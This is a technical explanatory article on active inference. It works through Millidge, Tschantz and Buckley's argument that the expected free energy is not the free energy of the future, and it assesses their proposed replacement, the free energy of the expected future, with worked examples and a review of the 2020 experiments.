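# Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley on the origin of the expected free energy

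## Active inference and the usual argument for the expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, developed chiefly by Karl Friston at University College London. In this theory, an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, has a probability model of its surroundings. It interprets its senses and chooses its actions by minimizing a free energy, a number that measures how badly its beliefs and model fit what it observes. The agent uses the variational free energy (VFE) for perception and the expected free energy (EFE) for planning. The EFE scores a sequence of future actions, and the agent is more likely to choose a sequence with a lower score. One part of the score favours getting what the agent wants, and another favours gaining information.

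Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the EFE is not simply the VFE extended into the future. They regard the free energy of the future (FEF) as the natural extension, but it discourages exploration, so the exploratory part of the EFE must have another source. They proposed replacing the EFE with the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which keeps the exploration and measures the gap between an agent's predicted and desired futures.

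Beren Millidge was then a doctoral student in informatics at the University of Edinburgh. Alexander Tschantz, also a doctoral student, and Christopher Buckley worked at the University of Sussex, as did Anil Seth, who joined them on some of the related papers. They published the replacement for the EFE before the critique. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) introduced the FEEF in February 2020 as an objective for learning agents, and left its comparison with the EFE to future work in a footnote. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* took up that comparison in April 2020 and came out in a journal in 2021. In March 2021, *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) widened the question to objectives outside active inference. Millidge (2021) gave a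 chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, to the same subject, and in the acknowledgements thanked the three Sussex researchers for a year's stay there.

### The variational free energy

Suppose a carton of milk has been open for some days. Whether the milk is fresh or sour is a hidden state, written x, because nobody can see it directly. The smell is an observation, written o. A generative model describes how the state produces the observation. The owner thinks the milk has a 20 per cent chance of being sour (the prior), and expects to notice an off smell nine times in ten if it is sour and one time in ten if it is fresh (the likelihood). An off smell then has an overall probability of 0.26. After noticing one, the owner should put the chance of sour milk at 69 per cent (the posterior).

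The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such beliefs are:

```
KL[Q || P] = E_Q[ ln Q − ln P ]
```

E_Q is the average under Q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. The divergence from the posterior about the milk to the prior is 0.57 nats.

With two hidden states anyone can work out the posterior by hand. A realistic model has far too many, so variational inference, the statistical method behind the VFE, settles for an approximate posterior Q(x|o) of some convenient shape and adjusts it until it fits. The trouble is that one cannot measure the fit against a true posterior one does not have. The VFE avoids this by comparing Q with the generative model p(o,x), which the agent does have:

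```
F = E_Q(x|o)[ ln Q(x|o) − ln p(o,x) ]
```

Writing p(o,x) as p(o|x)p(x) splits F in two:

```
F = KL[ Q(x|o) || p(x) ]  −  E_Q(x|o)[ ln p(o|x) ]
         complexity               accuracy
```

Accuracy is high when the believed states make the actual observation likely. Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from the prior, and it acts as a brake on reading too much into one observation. Writing p(o,x) the other way round, as p(x|o)p(o), gives

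```
F = −ln p(o)  +  KL[ Q(x|o) || p(x|o) ]
    surprise      error of the approximation
```

Surprise here means the negative log probability of the observation under the model. Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when the approximate posterior is exact. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, derive the same bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

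For the off-smelling milk, the surprise is 1.35 nats. If the owner ignores the smell and keeps the probability that the milk is off at 20 per cent, complexity is zero but accuracy is low, and F is 1.86. Raising the probability to 69 per cent adds 0.57 to complexity but improves accuracy by more than that, so F falls to 1.35 and the bound is tight.

The free energy principle, the wider theory to which active inference belongs, uses this statistical device to make a claim about living things. Parr and Friston start from the fact that organisms persist. An organism spends nearly all its time in a small share of its conceivable states, so the probability distribution over its states has low entropy. Under their assumptions, entropy is the long-run average of surprise, so anything that persists keeps its surprise low. Surprise is often too hard to compute, but the VFE is a computable upper bound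 on it. Perception lowers the VFE by changing the organism's beliefs, and action can also lower it by changing what there is to observe.

### Goals as a distribution, and the score of a policy

In early work on active inference, the agent acted to lower its current VFE. Planning is harder because the agent must judge a policy (a sequence of future actions) by observations it has not yet made. Parr and Friston show that if the VFE is applied unaltered, the accuracy terms for future steps drop out, because future observations are not yet in the model, and only a complexity term remains. The resulting beliefs about policies do not reflect the fact that outcomes will eventually be observed, which they call unsatisfying.

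The agent also needs goals. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, the goal is to maximize a number. Active inference instead represents goals as a probability distribution over observations, p~(o), which is high for what the agent wants and low for what it wants to avoid. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) equate the logarithm of this distribution with utility, so adding a constant to every utility leaves the distribution unchanged. Combining this distribution with the agent's beliefs gives a biased generative model, p~(o,x) ≈ p~(o)Q(x|o), which assigns high probability to the observations the agent wants. The agent then chooses what to do by supposing that it got what it wanted and inferring what it probably did. Parr and Friston give the example of shopping for food, in which people buy ingredients because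 they already believe they will have dinner later.

The EFE of a policy, for a single future step, is

```
G(policy) = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|policy) − ln p~(o,x) ]
```

Q(x|policy) is what the agent expects the hidden state to be if it follows the policy, before it has the new observation. The average runs over hidden states and observations together, with the observations drawn from the agent's own predictions, since no real ones are available. To see what the formula rewards, put p~(o)Q(x|o) in place of p~(o,x):

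```
G ≈ E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|policy) − ln Q(x|o) − ln p~(o) ]

  = − E_Q(o|policy)[ ln p~(o) ]
    − E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || Q(x|policy) ]
```

The first line of the result contains the extrinsic value, which is the average log probability that the wanted distribution gives to the predicted observations. The second contains the information gain, or epistemic value, which is how far the agent expects an observation to move its beliefs. Both have a minus sign, so an agent that makes G small makes both large. The result is approximate because the step treats the approximate posterior as the true one.

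In the earlier carton example, before anyone has smelled the carton, the owner has two possible policies. One is to sniff, which will produce a clean smell or an off one. The other is to leave the carton shut and smell nothing. The owner's wanted distribution assigns 0.5 to a clean smell, 0.4 to no smell and 0.1 to an off smell.

| Policy | Minus extrinsic value | Information gain | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|
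| Sniff | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Leave shut | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

On extrinsic value alone the owner would leave the carton shut, because of the one-in-four chance of a nasty smell. The information gain tips the balance towards sniffing. (There is another common way to divide the same total, into risk, the KL divergence from predicted to wanted observations, and ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the observation once the hidden state is known. For sniffing, these come to 0.54 and 0.33, which again makes 0.86 after rounding.)

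For longer plans, Millidge and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating the time steps as independent, so that a policy's score is the sum of its scores at each step. The best distribution over policies is then a softmax, an exponential rescaled so that the probabilities add to one:

```
Q(policy) ∝ exp( − sum over steps of G(policy) )
```

The owner of the milk sniffs with a probability of 51 per cent. Friston and colleagues also multiply G by a precision, a number expressing confidence in the choice of policy. A precision of ten would raise the probability to 63 per cent. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues print the softmax without its minus sign, which would make the worst policies the most probable. This is plainly a slip, since their preceding line has the exponential of minus the sum.

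### The usual argument

None of this yet explains why an agent should minimize G rather than some other function of the future. Friston and colleagues gave the standard answer, a *reductio ad absurdum*, in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), and Parr and Friston restate it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Anything that persists minimizes free energy, and its actions are no exception.
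2. In active inference an agent's actions follow from its beliefs about which policy it is pursuing. Those beliefs need a prior.
3. Suppose the prior did not favour policies that minimize free energy. The agent would then infer that it was pursuing other policies, and would go on to pursue them.
4. It would therefore not be a free-energy-minimizing creature, which contradicts the first step. So the agent must expect itself to choose policies that minimize free energy.
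5. The free energy of a policy depends on observations still to come. The agent can only average over the ones it predicts, and what it minimizes is the free energy expected under the policy.

This argument has force. The second step rules out the reply that an organism could keep its surprise low by luck or reflex whatever it believed about its own conduct, because in this theory beliefs about conduct produce the conduct. If the argument works, a creature without the prior would sooner or later stop being a creature of that kind, so the prior is not an extra assumption about what creatures enjoy. The 2015 paper ties the point to existence by arguing that a system that does not expect to keep its average surprise low does not expect to exist.

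Two other versions of the argument are shorter. Kaplan and Friston, in *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018), note that expected surprise is uncertainty, or mathematically an entropy. An agent whose policies minimize surprise must therefore minimize expected surprise, and one that can only do approximate inference must minimize the EFE instead. Friston, Rosch and colleagues, in *Deep temporal models and active inference* (2018), start by observing that beliefs cannot alter outcomes. Only action can lower surprise, and it can only affect future surprise. Recent experimental work, such as *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, introduces the EFE in much the same way, although other derivations now exist, including the one in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025).

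If the argument has a weak point, it is the fifth step. The first four steps support the claim that an agent expects to minimize its free energy in the future, but they don't determine a formula for that future free energy. When Parr and Friston state the contradiction, they write of policies that minimize "(expected) free energy", and they go from the VFE to the EFE by adding the word in parentheses. They describe the EFE as the VFE averaged over predicted outcomes, which is a mathematical claim that one can check and that Millidge and colleagues dispute.

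People wanted the argument to succeed because it seemed to solve an old problem in reinforcement learning. An agent that only pursues reward tends to settle on the first decent option it finds. Researchers can make it explore by keeping its choice of actions partly random, which is too slow when there are many possible actions, or by giving it a bonus for information or novelty. In their 2021 follow-up, Millidge and colleagues complain that researchers usually arrive at such bonuses by intuition and add them ad hoc to an existing objective. The EFE seems to need no bonus, because expanding its definition gives an information gain term in the same units as the extrinsic value. This term shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. An owner who is already certain about the milk learns nothing by sniffing it, so the choice depends only on preferences. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active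 inference on discrete state-spaces*, add that several older objectives are special cases of the EFE. With no preferences at all, for instance, it reduces to information gain.

The balance between curiosity and goals still depends partly on how sharply peaked we make the wanted distribution. If the owner of the milk gives an off smell a wanted probability of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and adds the difference to the clean smell, the EFE of sniffing rises from 0.86 to 1.17 and the owner leaves the carton shut. The theory gives a reason for including the information term at all, but only if minimizing free energy into the future produces that term. If it doesn't, the term has been added by hand here too.

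## The case that expected free energy is not free energy in the future

Friston and his co-authors have described the EFE as "of the same form" as the VFE, and elsewhere as following from it. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) pointed out that such remarks make the EFE look like the only objective an active inference agent could have. They separated the 2015 version of the theory into its inference method, its rule for choosing actions and its objective. The first two still worked with a different objective, such as empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. The rest of active inference therefore does not require the EFE. The free energy principle might still single it out for some other reason, and Millidge and colleagues set out to check whether it does.

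### Two conditions and a formula that meets them

Nobody can say whether the EFE is the VFE carried into the future without first deciding what would count as such a thing. Millidge and colleagues propose two conditions, both taken from what makes the VFE useful in the present:

1. It must be a KL divergence between an approximate posterior and a generative model, so that minimizing it improves the posterior.
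2. It must be an upper bound on the negative expected log evidence, which is

```
− E_Q(o|policy)[ ln p~(o) ]
```

This is the surprise the agent expects if it follows the policy, measured against the observations it wants. In the milk example, it is the column headed "minus extrinsic value". The condition about the bound matters more, because if a quantity isn't an upper bound on surprise, an agent could minimize it while its surprise went up.

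To get a formula, the authors start from the VFE and change only what the future forces them to change. They make the distributions depend on the policy, use the biased generative model, and average over the observations the agent predicts. The result is the free energy of the future:

```
FEF = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|o) − ln p~(o,x) ]

    = E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || p~(o,x) ]
```

The second line shows that the FEF meets the first condition. (For a fixed observation, p~(o,x) does not add up to one over the hidden states, so this is a KL divergence only in the loose sense in which the VFE is one.) For the bound, write the evidence as a sum over hidden states, then multiply and divide by the approximate posterior:

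```
− E_Q(o|policy) ln p~(o)

  = − E_Q(o|policy) ln Σ_x Q(x|o) · [ p~(o,x) / Q(x|o) ]

  ≤ − E_Q(o|policy) Σ_x Q(x|o) · ln [ p~(o,x) / Q(x|o) ]

  = FEF
```

The bound again follows from Jensen's inequality, applied once for each possible observation. As with the VFE, the gap between the two sides is the average error of the approximate posterior, so better inference tightens the bound.

Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the FEF is equivalent to the "predicted free energy" that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Markovic (2018) had already introduced in *Active Inference, Belief Propagation, and the Bethe Approximation*. Schwöbel and colleagues computed it with the Bethe approximation, a method from statistical physics that keeps the dependence between neighbouring time steps. According to van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*,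 agents that plan with this quantity do not seek informative states.

### One term apart

Written side by side, the FEF and the EFE are nearly the same:

```
FEF = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|o)      − ln p~(o,x) ]

EFE = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|policy) − ln p~(o,x) ]
```

The FEF has the posterior where the EFE has the prior. Subtracting one from the other removes the generative model altogether:

```
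FEF − EFE = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(x|o) − ln Q(x|policy) ]

          = E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || Q(x|policy) ]

          = information gain
```

So the EFE is the FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is in the EFE "by construction" and does not come from variational inference. If they are right, the EFE's definition includes a hand-added exploration bonus after all.

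The identity alone can't establish this. The FEF is also the EFE plus the information gain, so a defender of the EFE could argue that the FEF is the one that deviates. The two conditions decide between these readings, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should dispute the conditions.

Others agree that the EFE does not have the form of a VFE. Van de Laar and colleagues note that in the VFE the distribution used to take the average also appears inside the logarithm, which is not the case in the EFE. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, attributes the loss of the KL structure to averaging over unseen outcomes. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) recovers the EFE from the VFE, but by adding corrections to its entropy terms. A strict reader could make the same complaint about the FEF. It averages over observations and states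 together but has only the posterior over states inside the logarithm, so it is an average of free energies, one for each observation the agent might make. That still seems a fair reading of "the free energy of the future" when the future is unknown.

### Which way the bound runs

With exact inference, the EFE equals the expected surprise (the negative expected log evidence) minus the information gain. Information gain is never negative, so the EFE is a lower bound on expected surprise, whereas the VFE is an upper bound on surprise.

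In the milk carton example, sniffing has a higher expected surprise than leaving the carton shut (1.11 nats against 0.92) but a lower EFE. An owner who minimizes the EFE therefore leans towards sniffing, while one who minimizes the FEF leans towards leaving the carton shut. Reducing an upper bound on surprise limits how large the surprise can be, but reducing a lower bound does not, because an agent can also do that by widening the gap between the bound and the surprise.

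This assumes that the agent's posterior is exact. In an appendix, Millidge and colleagues drop the assumption and get three terms:

```
EFE =   negative expected log evidence
      + posterior error     E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || p(x|o) ]
      − information gain    E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || Q(x|policy) ]
```

The EFE is therefore an upper bound on the expected surprise whenever the posterior error is larger than the information gain. Suppose the owner sniffs but ignores every smell, and still believes the milk has a 20 per cent chance of being sour. The information gain is then zero. The posterior error, averaged over the two smells, is 0.31, and the EFE of sniffing is 1.43, above the expected surprise of 1.11.

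Millidge and colleagues expect this case to be rare, because variational inference works to shrink the posterior error while the agent works to increase the information gain. According to Millidge's thesis, the EFE is likely to be above the expected surprise early on, when inference is poor, and minimizing the EFE helps at that stage. As inference improves, the information gain should overtake the error, and the EFE should fall below the expected surprise. If the agent has nothing left to learn and makes no errors, both terms vanish and the EFE equals the expected surprise. The agent may never reach that point if the world keeps producing new hidden states, such as the state of each new carton of milk.

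### Whether the FEF discourages exploration

The abstract of *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* makes a stronger claim, that the FEF "actively discourages exploratory behaviour". It rests on splitting the FEF the way one splits the VFE:

```
FEF = − E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln p~(o|x) ]  +  information gain
            minus accuracy                   complexity
```

Information gain now has a plus sign, so minimizing the FEF seems to discourage it. Millidge writes that an agent that minimizes the FEF in effect tries to maximize reward while learning as little as it can about its environment. He thinks this could help when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, because a policy that strays from the data often does badly.

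A small example tests the claim. There are two hidden states, each with a probability of one half, and two possible observations, which the agent wants equally, so p~(o) is one half for each. Inference is exact. The agent can choose between three actions:

- It can read a perfect cue, which gives one observation in the first state and the other in the second.
- It can watch a coin toss, which gives either observation at random whatever the state.
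- It can watch a constant signal, which always gives the same observation.

Only the cue is informative, and it provides ln 2 (0.693) nats of information. The table uses the biased generative model p~(o)Q(x\|o), from which Millidge and colleagues obtain the EFE's exploratory term.

| Action | Minus accuracy | Complexity | FEF | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
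| Constant signal | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The EFE favours reading the cue. The FEF is the same for all three actions, so it gives the agent no reason to read or avoid the cue. Reading the cue adds 0.693 to the complexity term but improves the accuracy term by the same amount, because knowing the state makes the observation perfectly predictable.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers, because substituting p~(o)Q(x|o) into the definition of the FEF cancels the two posteriors and leaves only the negative expected log evidence. The paper's appendix also shows that the FEF reduces to the evidence term when the approximate posterior equals the true one. The abstract's claim is therefore true of the complexity term if accuracy stays fixed. With this model and exact inference, however, accuracy changes, and the FEF as a whole neither rewards nor penalizes information gain.

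This result depends on the model. Suppose instead that the agent wants the two observations equally whatever the hidden state, and that states and observations are independent in its biased model, so that p~(o,x) is p~(o)Q(x|policy). The FEF of the cue then rises to 1.386 while that of the other two actions stays at 0.693, so the FEF does discourage exploration. But the EFE is now 0.693 for all three actions, so it no longer favors exploration. Under both models, the two quantities differ by the information gain.

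The main argument still holds after this correction. Exploration does not follow from minimizing free energy into the future if the natural extension does not reward information, whether or not it also penalizes information.

### Attempts to derive the EFE

The comparison with the FEF would matter less if the EFE could be derived from the expected log evidence in some other way. Millidge and colleagues go through several attempts at such a derivation in an appendix.

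The most obvious one repeats the derivation of the FEF but multiplies and divides by the prior Q(x|policy) instead of the posterior. Jensen's inequality then gives

```
− E_Q(o|policy) ln p~(o)

  ≤ E_Q(o|policy)Q(x|policy)[ ln Q(x|policy) − ln p~(o,x) ]
```

The expression in brackets is the one in the EFE, and the bound has the right direction, but the average is taken over the wrong distribution. The EFE samples the observation and the state jointly, whereas this average samples them separately, so it pairs sour milk with a clean smell as often as it would if smell had nothing to do with freshness.

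One could derive the EFE from free energy in the future by assuming that observations and hidden states are independent, but Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley object that this defeats the purpose of having hidden states in the model. One could also assume that the posterior equals the prior, but then the agent never infers anything and the information gain is zero. The two assumptions are equivalent, because if the posterior equals the prior after every possible observation, observations carry no information about the state. Under either assumption, the derivation reaches the EFE only when the exploratory term it was meant to explain is zero.

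Thomas Parr took another route in his 2019 doctoral thesis at University College London. He began with the KL divergence from the agent's predictions about states and observations to the biased generative model. It cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

```
KL[ p(o,x|policy) || p~(o,x) ] ≥ 0

FEF ≥ − E_p(o|policy)[ ln p(o|policy) ]
```

The right-hand side of the second line is the entropy of the predicted observations. Millidge and colleagues drop a minus sign when they reproduce the proof, but the last line is correct. The next step in the proof is to replace the posterior in the FEF with the prior, which turns the FEF into the EFE. The conclusion drawn is that the EFE is also at least as large as the entropy.

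The authors object that the bound is on the entropy of the agent's predicted observations, whereas they wanted a bound on the expected log evidence, which depends on the agent's preferences. They also object that the proof again requires the prior and the posterior to be the same, which they regard as fatal. The perfect cue is a counterexample to the bound, which requires the EFE to be at least as large as the entropy of the predicted observations. That entropy is 0.693, and the EFE is 0. The inequality does hold for the coin toss and the constant signal, the actions from which the agent learns nothing.

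Millidge and colleagues grant that Parr's assumption might be defensible in continuous time, once inference has settled and beliefs have stopped changing. In discrete time, the agent gets its prior by adjusting its last posterior for how it expects the state to have changed, and a new observation will generally shift its beliefs away from that prior.

They mention another approach that starts from the steady state a living system maintains and derives the EFE as a special case of a Gibbs free energy, a quantity borrowed from thermodynamics. They reply that somebody would then have to explain why an agent should minimize the Gibbs free energy, though they don't claim that this refutes the approach.

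### What the authors concede

None of this shows that the EFE is a bad objective, as Millidge and colleagues say. They accept the argument that exploring sets an agent back at first but helps it later, so an agent that uses the EFE may well reach more of its preferred outcomes. They add that this is the usual argument for exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, and that it justifies the EFE by its results, not its derivation. They welcome the loss of the derivation because, like Biehl and colleagues, they want researchers to try other objectives. Their own candidate is the FEEF. They leave open which objective the free energy principle requires, if any.

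The result also covers only models in which time runs in discrete steps and the agent scores each step separately. The separate scoring could explain part of the finding. Sniffing the milk is useful mostly because the owner can then decide whether to drink it, and an agent that scores the sniff and the drink as unrelated gives the sniff no credit for the better decision. Millidge and colleagues find it intuitive that a proper treatment of uncertainty should produce the right amount of exploration without any bonus. They suspect that deriving this exploration would take a model with connected time steps, in which the agent also represents how it will learn.

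The free energy principle began in continuous time, where an agent has beliefs about a hidden state's motion as well as its current value. Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley allow that the EFE, the FEF and the log evidence may be related there in ways that disappear in discrete time, and that such a relation could provide the principled origin for exploration that they failed to find.

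## The proposed replacement and how it was tested

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley build their replacement on a simple idea about planning: an agent should choose the policy that brings the future it predicts closest to the future it wants. The free energy of the expected future is the KL divergence between the two:

```
FEEF = KL[ Q(o,x|policy) || p~(o,x) ]

     = E_Q(o,x|policy)[ ln Q(o,x|policy) − ln p~(o,x) ]
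```

Q(o,x|policy) is the agent's unbiased forecast of states and observations, and p~(o,x) is the biased generative model. The agent can't revise either of them at will, so it can only reduce the divergence between them by choosing a different policy.

To split the FEEF, write the forecast as Q(x|policy)Q(o|x) and the biased model as p~(o)Q(x|o), the form that gave the EFE its exploratory term:

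```
FEEF ≈   E_Q(x|policy) KL[ Q(o|x) || p~(o) ]          extrinsic term

       − E_Q(o|policy) KL[ Q(x|o) || Q(x|policy) ]    information gain
```

The information gain is the same as in the EFE. The extrinsic term differs, because it compares whole distributions where the EFE takes only the average of −ln p~(o). The extra piece is the average of ln Q(o|x), which is minus the ambiguity. The FEEF is therefore related to the two earlier quantities as follows:

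```
FEEF = EFE − ambiguity

     = FEF − entropy of the predicted observations
```

### The case for the FEEF

Millidge and colleagues give three reasons to prefer the FEEF. It has a plain meaning, which the EFE lacks, and it keeps the information gain. An agent can also use it for both perception and planning, whereas an agent that plans with the EFE needs the VFE for perception.

The FEEF also separates the agent's predictions from its preferences more clearly. The agent keeps an unbiased model, learned from experience, and makes a temporary copy that it biases towards its preferences. It is hard to see how an agent with only a biased model could make accurate predictions, since the bias would distort them too. The authors add that the EFE also seems to need two models, one for inference and one for planning, and that one could read the second model in the FEEF as just a list of preferences.

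The third reason rests on a short derivation. Split the forecast the other way, into Q(o)Q(x|o), and suppose that the agent has now made the observation ô. All the probability in Q(o) sits on ô, so ln Q(ô) is zero and the average over observations disappears. What remains is

```
E_Q(x|ô)[ ln Q(x|ô) − ln p~(ô,x) ]
```

This is the VFE with the biased model in place of the ordinary one. It becomes the ordinary VFE if we also assume that the biased and unbiased models agree about the present. Millidge and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that it is useless to want the present to be different. It would also be enough to make the weaker assumption that the preferences affect only p~(o) and the model keeps the true posterior. The preferences then add a constant once the observation is fixed, so the best belief about the hidden state is unchanged. The derivation also needs discrete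 observations, because the entropy of a single point is not zero when observations are continuous.

The authors suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires the FEEF, and that perception and planning are the same minimization with different information. But the FEF also becomes the VFE once the observation is known, because it differs from the FEEF only by the entropy of the predicted observations, which is then zero.

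When Millidge and colleagues judged the EFE, they treated it as vital that a free energy of the future be an upper bound on expected surprise. The FEEF also fails this condition. With exact inference and discrete observations, it equals the expected surprise minus the entropy of the predicted observations, so it is a lower bound, and never a tighter one than the EFE. For sniffing the milk, the expected surprise is 1.11, the EFE 0.86 and the FEEF 0.54. Millidge and colleagues justify the FEEF as a divergence rather than as a bound on surprise. That position is coherent, but it fits poorly with their remark that the FEEF is arguably a better continuation of the VFE than the EFE is.

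Parr and Friston had already proposed a single objective for the present and the future, the generalised free energy. It too treats future observations as unknowns about which the agent has beliefs:

```
GFE = E_Q(o,x)[ ln Q(o) + ln Q(x) − ln p~(o,x) ]
```

The generalised free energy has separate beliefs about observations and states, whereas the FEEF has a joint belief about both. It also uses a single generative model, p(o|x)p(x)p~(o), which adds the preferences as an extra factor to an otherwise unbiased model. Substituting this model and ignoring its normalizing constant gives risk plus ambiguity, which is the EFE. The generalised free energy therefore keeps the ambiguity term that the FEEF drops.

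### Whether it can replace the EFE

Millidge and colleagues call the FEEF a relatively straightforward "plug-in replacement" for the EFE in many agents. They say the two kinds of agent will necessarily explore in the same way because their information gain terms match. The three actions from the earlier example are a counterexample when the agent wants every observation equally.

| Action | Extrinsic term | Information gain | FEEF | EFE |
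|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Constant signal | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The EFE gives the agent a reason to choose the cue over the coin toss, from which it learns nothing, but the FEEF does not. With this biased model and exact inference, the FEEF reduces to the divergence between predicted and wanted observations. The cue and the coin both produce each observation half the time, which is exactly what the agent wants, so the divergence is zero for both, regardless of why the observations vary.

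The milk example shows how this can change a decision. Under the original preferences both objectives favour sniffing, the FEEF by a wider margin (0.54 against 0.92 for leaving the carton shut). If the owner has a blocked nose and perceives an off smell 26 per cent of the time whatever the state of the milk, the EFE of sniffing rises to 1.11, which favours leaving the carton shut. The FEEF of sniffing stays at 0.54, which still favours sniffing. The two objectives can also disagree when the nose works. With the stronger dislike of off smells considered earlier (a wanted probability of 0.02), the EFE favoured leaving the carton shut, but the FEEF of sniffing is 0.85, so under the FEEF the owner should still sniff.

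Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley acknowledge that the difference comes from the extrinsic term, which draws the agent towards states where its model is less certain of the outcome. They count this as a second exploratory term that the EFE lacks. "Exploratory" seems generous, because the agent can reduce some of this uncertainty by looking, but not the ambiguity. The pull is also limited, since the agent seeks observations only as varied as p~(o), so a coin toss scores badly if p~(o) strongly favours one observation.

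The information gain is less secure still, because it depends on how one writes down the preferences. Many recent papers on active inference express them as wanted states and leave the likelihood unbiased, so that p~(o,x) is p(o|x)p~(x). The likelihood then appears in both the forecast and the wanted model, and it cancels:

```
FEEF = KL[ Q(o|x)Q(x|policy) || p(o|x)p~(x) ]

     = KL[ Q(x|policy) || p~(x) ]
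```

This is risk over states, and it no longer depends on observations, so replacing them with random noise would not change the score of any policy. If the agent in the three-action example wants the two states equally, the FEEF is zero for all three actions. The EFE is zero for the cue and the constant signal and 0.693 for the coin toss, so it penalizes noise but doesn't favour the cue over the constant signal. The remaining formula is the objective of KL control, an older method from reinforcement learning for agents that can see the state directly.

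When ambiguity is the same for every policy, the EFE and the FEEF differ by a constant, so replacing one with the other doesn't change how policies are ranked. This happens, for example, when a sensor is equally noisy everywhere. The group's only experiments with the FEEF were of this kind.

### The experiments of 2020

Tschantz and colleagues introduced the FEEF in a paper meant to show that ideas from active inference could work on harder tasks than the small, discrete problems on which most researchers had tried them. They treated reward as an observation and set the agent's preferred distribution over rewards to a bell curve of unit variance, centred on the highest reward available in the task. They also treated the parameters of the agent's model as hidden variables, so that the agent could gain information about how the world works as well as about the world's current state.

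The model was an ensemble, a set of neural networks that each learned from different batches of the agent's experience to predict the next state. Disagreement between the networks was used as a measure of uncertainty about the parameters. Tschantz and colleagues computed the information gain by subtracting the average entropy of the networks' separate predictions from the entropy of their pooled prediction. The gain is zero when every network predicts the same distribution, however noisy, because the two entropies are then equal, and it is large when the networks confidently predict different outcomes.

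The agent planned with the cross-entropy method. It sampled 700 candidate action sequences, each 30 steps long, kept the best 70, and sampled the next 700 from a distribution fitted to those 70. After seven rounds it carried out the first action and planned again. In its first episode it acted at random, and it retrained its networks from scratch after each episode.

A policy should maximize the negative FEEF, which is the information gain minus the divergence between predicted and wanted rewards. The derivation in the paper's appendix has these signs, but the equation in the main text reverses them, which would describe an agent that avoids both information and reward.

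| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | Reward-only agent; variance-seeking agent | Optimal after one episode; the others failed on average |
| Cup Catch | Only at the goal | The same two agents | All similar, levelling off after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping | Continuous | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially higher reward |
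| Ant Maze | None | Random actions | Covered substantially more of the maze in 35 episodes |

The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds, or four for the maze. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb the other, and it receives no reward until it gets there. The reward-only agent stayed in the region that random actions can reach, while the agent that minimized the FEEF visited almost every combination of position and speed. The variance-seeking agent, which pursued reward plus a bonus for transitions with high predicted variance, failed. This is some evidence that information gain works better than a cruder measure of uncertainty. In Cup Catch, where the agent swings a ball into a cup, Tschantz and colleagues suspect that random movements find the goal often enough to make directed exploration unnecessary.

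The Half Cheetah result is weaker evidence about the objective. Soft actor-critic, a leading method at the time, learns without a model of its environment, and Tschantz and colleagues note that methods with a model need far less experience. They did not run their own agent on this task without the information gain, so its advantage over soft actor-critic could come entirely from the model and the planner. In the maze, they compared the agent with random behaviour, which is easy to beat.

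The experiments did not compare the FEEF with the EFE. Adding the EFE as a baseline would probably have made no difference, because the reward model had a fixed variance of one. The ambiguity about reward was therefore constant, and the two objectives would have ranked the policies alike. With equal variances, the extrinsic term reduces to half the squared distance between the predicted reward and the maximum. The agent also saw the true state of its environment at every step, so it had no hidden state to infer and could gain information only about the model's parameters. The experiments support the usefulness of an information bonus when rewards are rare, which the critics of the EFE's derivation had never disputed.

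Schneider's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt reaches a similar position. He found that the information-seeking part of active inference let an agent systematically explore difficult environments with sparse rewards. On simulated robotic manipulation tasks, he got comparable performance after replacing information gain with lautum information, which reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. But he doubts the mathematical soundness of the claim that active inference explains curiosity.

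### Goals as a prior or as a separate variable

Soft actor-critic belongs to a family of methods called control as inference, which, like active inference, treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference. Yet only active inference has an information gain term. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) trace this difference to where each theory puts the agent's goals.

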